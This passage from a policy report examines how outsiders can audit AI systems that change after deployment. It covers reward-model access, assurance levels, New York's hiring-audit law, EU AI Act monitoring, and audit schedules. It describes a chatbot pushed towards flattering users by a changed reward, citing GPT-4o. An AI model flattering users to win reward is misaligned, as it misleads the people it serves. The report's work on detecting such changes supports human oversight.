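| A new helpfulness model subtracts only a third of a point for flattery | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 |
| A new user-rating model adds 2 points for flattery | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 |

Each of these changes would push the chatbot towards flattery, and a new standing instruction could do the same without any change in the reward. An outsider who saw only the chatbot's answers could not tell which had happened, and each cause needs a different repair. In the GPT-4o case, users could see the flattery, but only OpenAI could connect it with the new reward signal.

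Better access answers some of these questions.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the system treats test cases, and whether that has changed | Why it changed, and how the system treated real people |
| Decision logs | How the system treated real people and, if recorded, which version decided | Whether the logs are complete, and what training rewarded |
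| Reward models, past versions and weights | Which part of the reward changed, and what it favours | Whether training really used this reward, and whether people are better off |

Logs can support large audits by outsiders. Baumeister and colleagues demonstrated FairMon on a European database of moderation decisions, to which Instagram alone adds about 5.5 million records a day. But the companies write these records themselves. Guidehouse had a similar difficulty with Meta because it could not independently check the company's impression counts.

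An auditor with access to the reward models could score a frozen test set with the old and new versions, then recompute the totals with the old and new weights. In the example, this would identify the cause at once. The auditor would also have to confirm that the training software used those models and weights. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows that even a developer can be mistaken about what its software rewards.

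*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for safety and security audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks on the work and relies heavily on the company's statements. This could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and would reveal glaring faults but not deliberate concealment. A second-level audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor checks that the model examined is the one in use, and can detect a company that reports only its favourable test results. The third level requires continuous access for several years, including to all major training runs, and might cost several million dollars a year. The top level is meant to work even if the company tries hard to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

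On this scale, a second-level audit could probably show what a disclosed reward model favours, but ruling out an undisclosed reward model would require a third-level audit.

### What New York and the European Union require

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it had a bias audit in the year before its use, as the city's consumer and worker protection commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the city council. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must compare selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

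The one-year limit runs from the date of the audit, whether or not the tool has changed since. The audit is also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only one type of bias against a few groups. The audit would detect a preference for elite universities only if that preference also changed the rates for those groups.

Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The agency found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. DLA Piper reports that the agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. These findings show that a legal deadline is of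 little use if nobody checks the audits properly, but they are little evidence of whether a yearly audit can work.

The European Union has chosen monitoring instead of a yearly audit. Article 72 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter IX*) requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, so that they can check whether it still complies with the Act. They must also write a monitoring plan. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to issue guidance on these plans, including a template.

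The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties, the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), says that rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by October 2026. The monitoring duty exists to check compliance with these rules, so it will probably have little effect before they apply.

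Even then, a company that builds a hiring system on a rented model will have to monitor a model it does not control. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to such a model.

### Calendar audits, triggered audits and continuous checks

An audit at a fixed date does not depend on anyone reporting that something changed. A regulator can easily check that it took place, and it can catch drift that comes from the applicants rather than the model. But the result becomes outdated. Suppose a provider changes a model three times a year on average, at random times. An annual audit then describes the current model for only about 32% of the year. Quarterly audits would raise this to 70% at four times the price. Many changes do not affect fairness, so an old audit is often still roughly right, but its reader cannot tell whether it is.

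Facchini prefers audits triggered by a change in the model, such as a retirement notice, a redirect or a new version identifier. This puts the effort where the risk is, and it need not take long. One of Facchini's runs of 5,400 calls took little more than an hour. Outsiders could not fully examine a system like Cursor's Composer after every change, because it can have a new version every five hours. The provider and the regulator would therefore have to agree on which changes are large enough to require an audit, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this. Triggered audits also miss unannounced changes and drift without a triggering event.

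Comparing audits from before and after a model update can also understate how much a gap between groups has grown. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, give an example in which the old model has no gap between two groups and the updated one has a gap of 5 percentage points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the audit finds an average gap of 2 points in the old model by chance alone, because it counts a difference in either direction as a gap. Chance hardly inflates the updated model's gap, because that gap is large. The audit therefore reports an increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten audits reduces the noise but doesn't correct this error.

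Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits of updated models and computed confidence intervals from the same data using two standard methods. The first method gave a definite answer in 81 audits, of which 3 were wrong. The second gave one in 419, of which 43 were wrong, including 13 that showed a reduction in the gap when there was none. An auditor who wanted clear verdicts would be tempted to choose the second method. Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding in advance how large a change matters and reporting each group's results separately, since a gap can shrink because one group is doing worse.

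Continuous in-house checks can be the fastest of the three. A developer can examine every new reward model before using it, and a company that rents a model can run a fairness monitor on its own decisions. The renter should record which version answered each request, as Facchini advises, so that it can match a shift in its decisions to a change of model. But the people who choose the tests and thresholds work for the company that would be harmed by bad results. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o even though its own testers had doubts about it. A renter has more reason to complain about the provider's model, but it cannot see the reward used to train that model.

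Brundage and colleagues would combine all three, matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. They would state the version and settings each verdict depends on, and the verdict would lapse when these change. This seems right for rented models, because an expiry condition is easy to add and lets a regulator see when an old audit no longer counts. But it works only if the provider has to disclose the change, and the contracts Facchini read don't require this. For a model a company runs itself and rarely updates, an annual audit with a simple monitor in between may be enough.

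### Replaying old versions

A provider could settle much of this by archiving every version of a model for two years, together with its reward models, their weights and the live decisions. An independent auditor would then run the same confidential tests several times on every version to measure the noise, and use live outcomes to identify which changes had harmed people. The auditor could then calculate how long each harm would have lasted under annual audits, triggered audits and continuous checks, and what each schedule would have cost.

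If nearly all the harmful changes followed a recorded update, triggered audits would be the best choice. If many appeared between updates, only continuous checks would catch them in time. If harmful changes were rare and small, the annual audit would be good enough and probably the cheapest.

The same archive could show how much access auditors need. One team would see only outputs, a second would also see the logs, and a third would see both, plus the reward models and weights. Each team would say which versions were worse and why. If the first team found the harmful versions but could not explain them, regulators could leave routine checks to outsiders with ordinary access and demand the reward models only after a failure. If the first team missed many of the harmful versions, auditors would need the reward models from the start.
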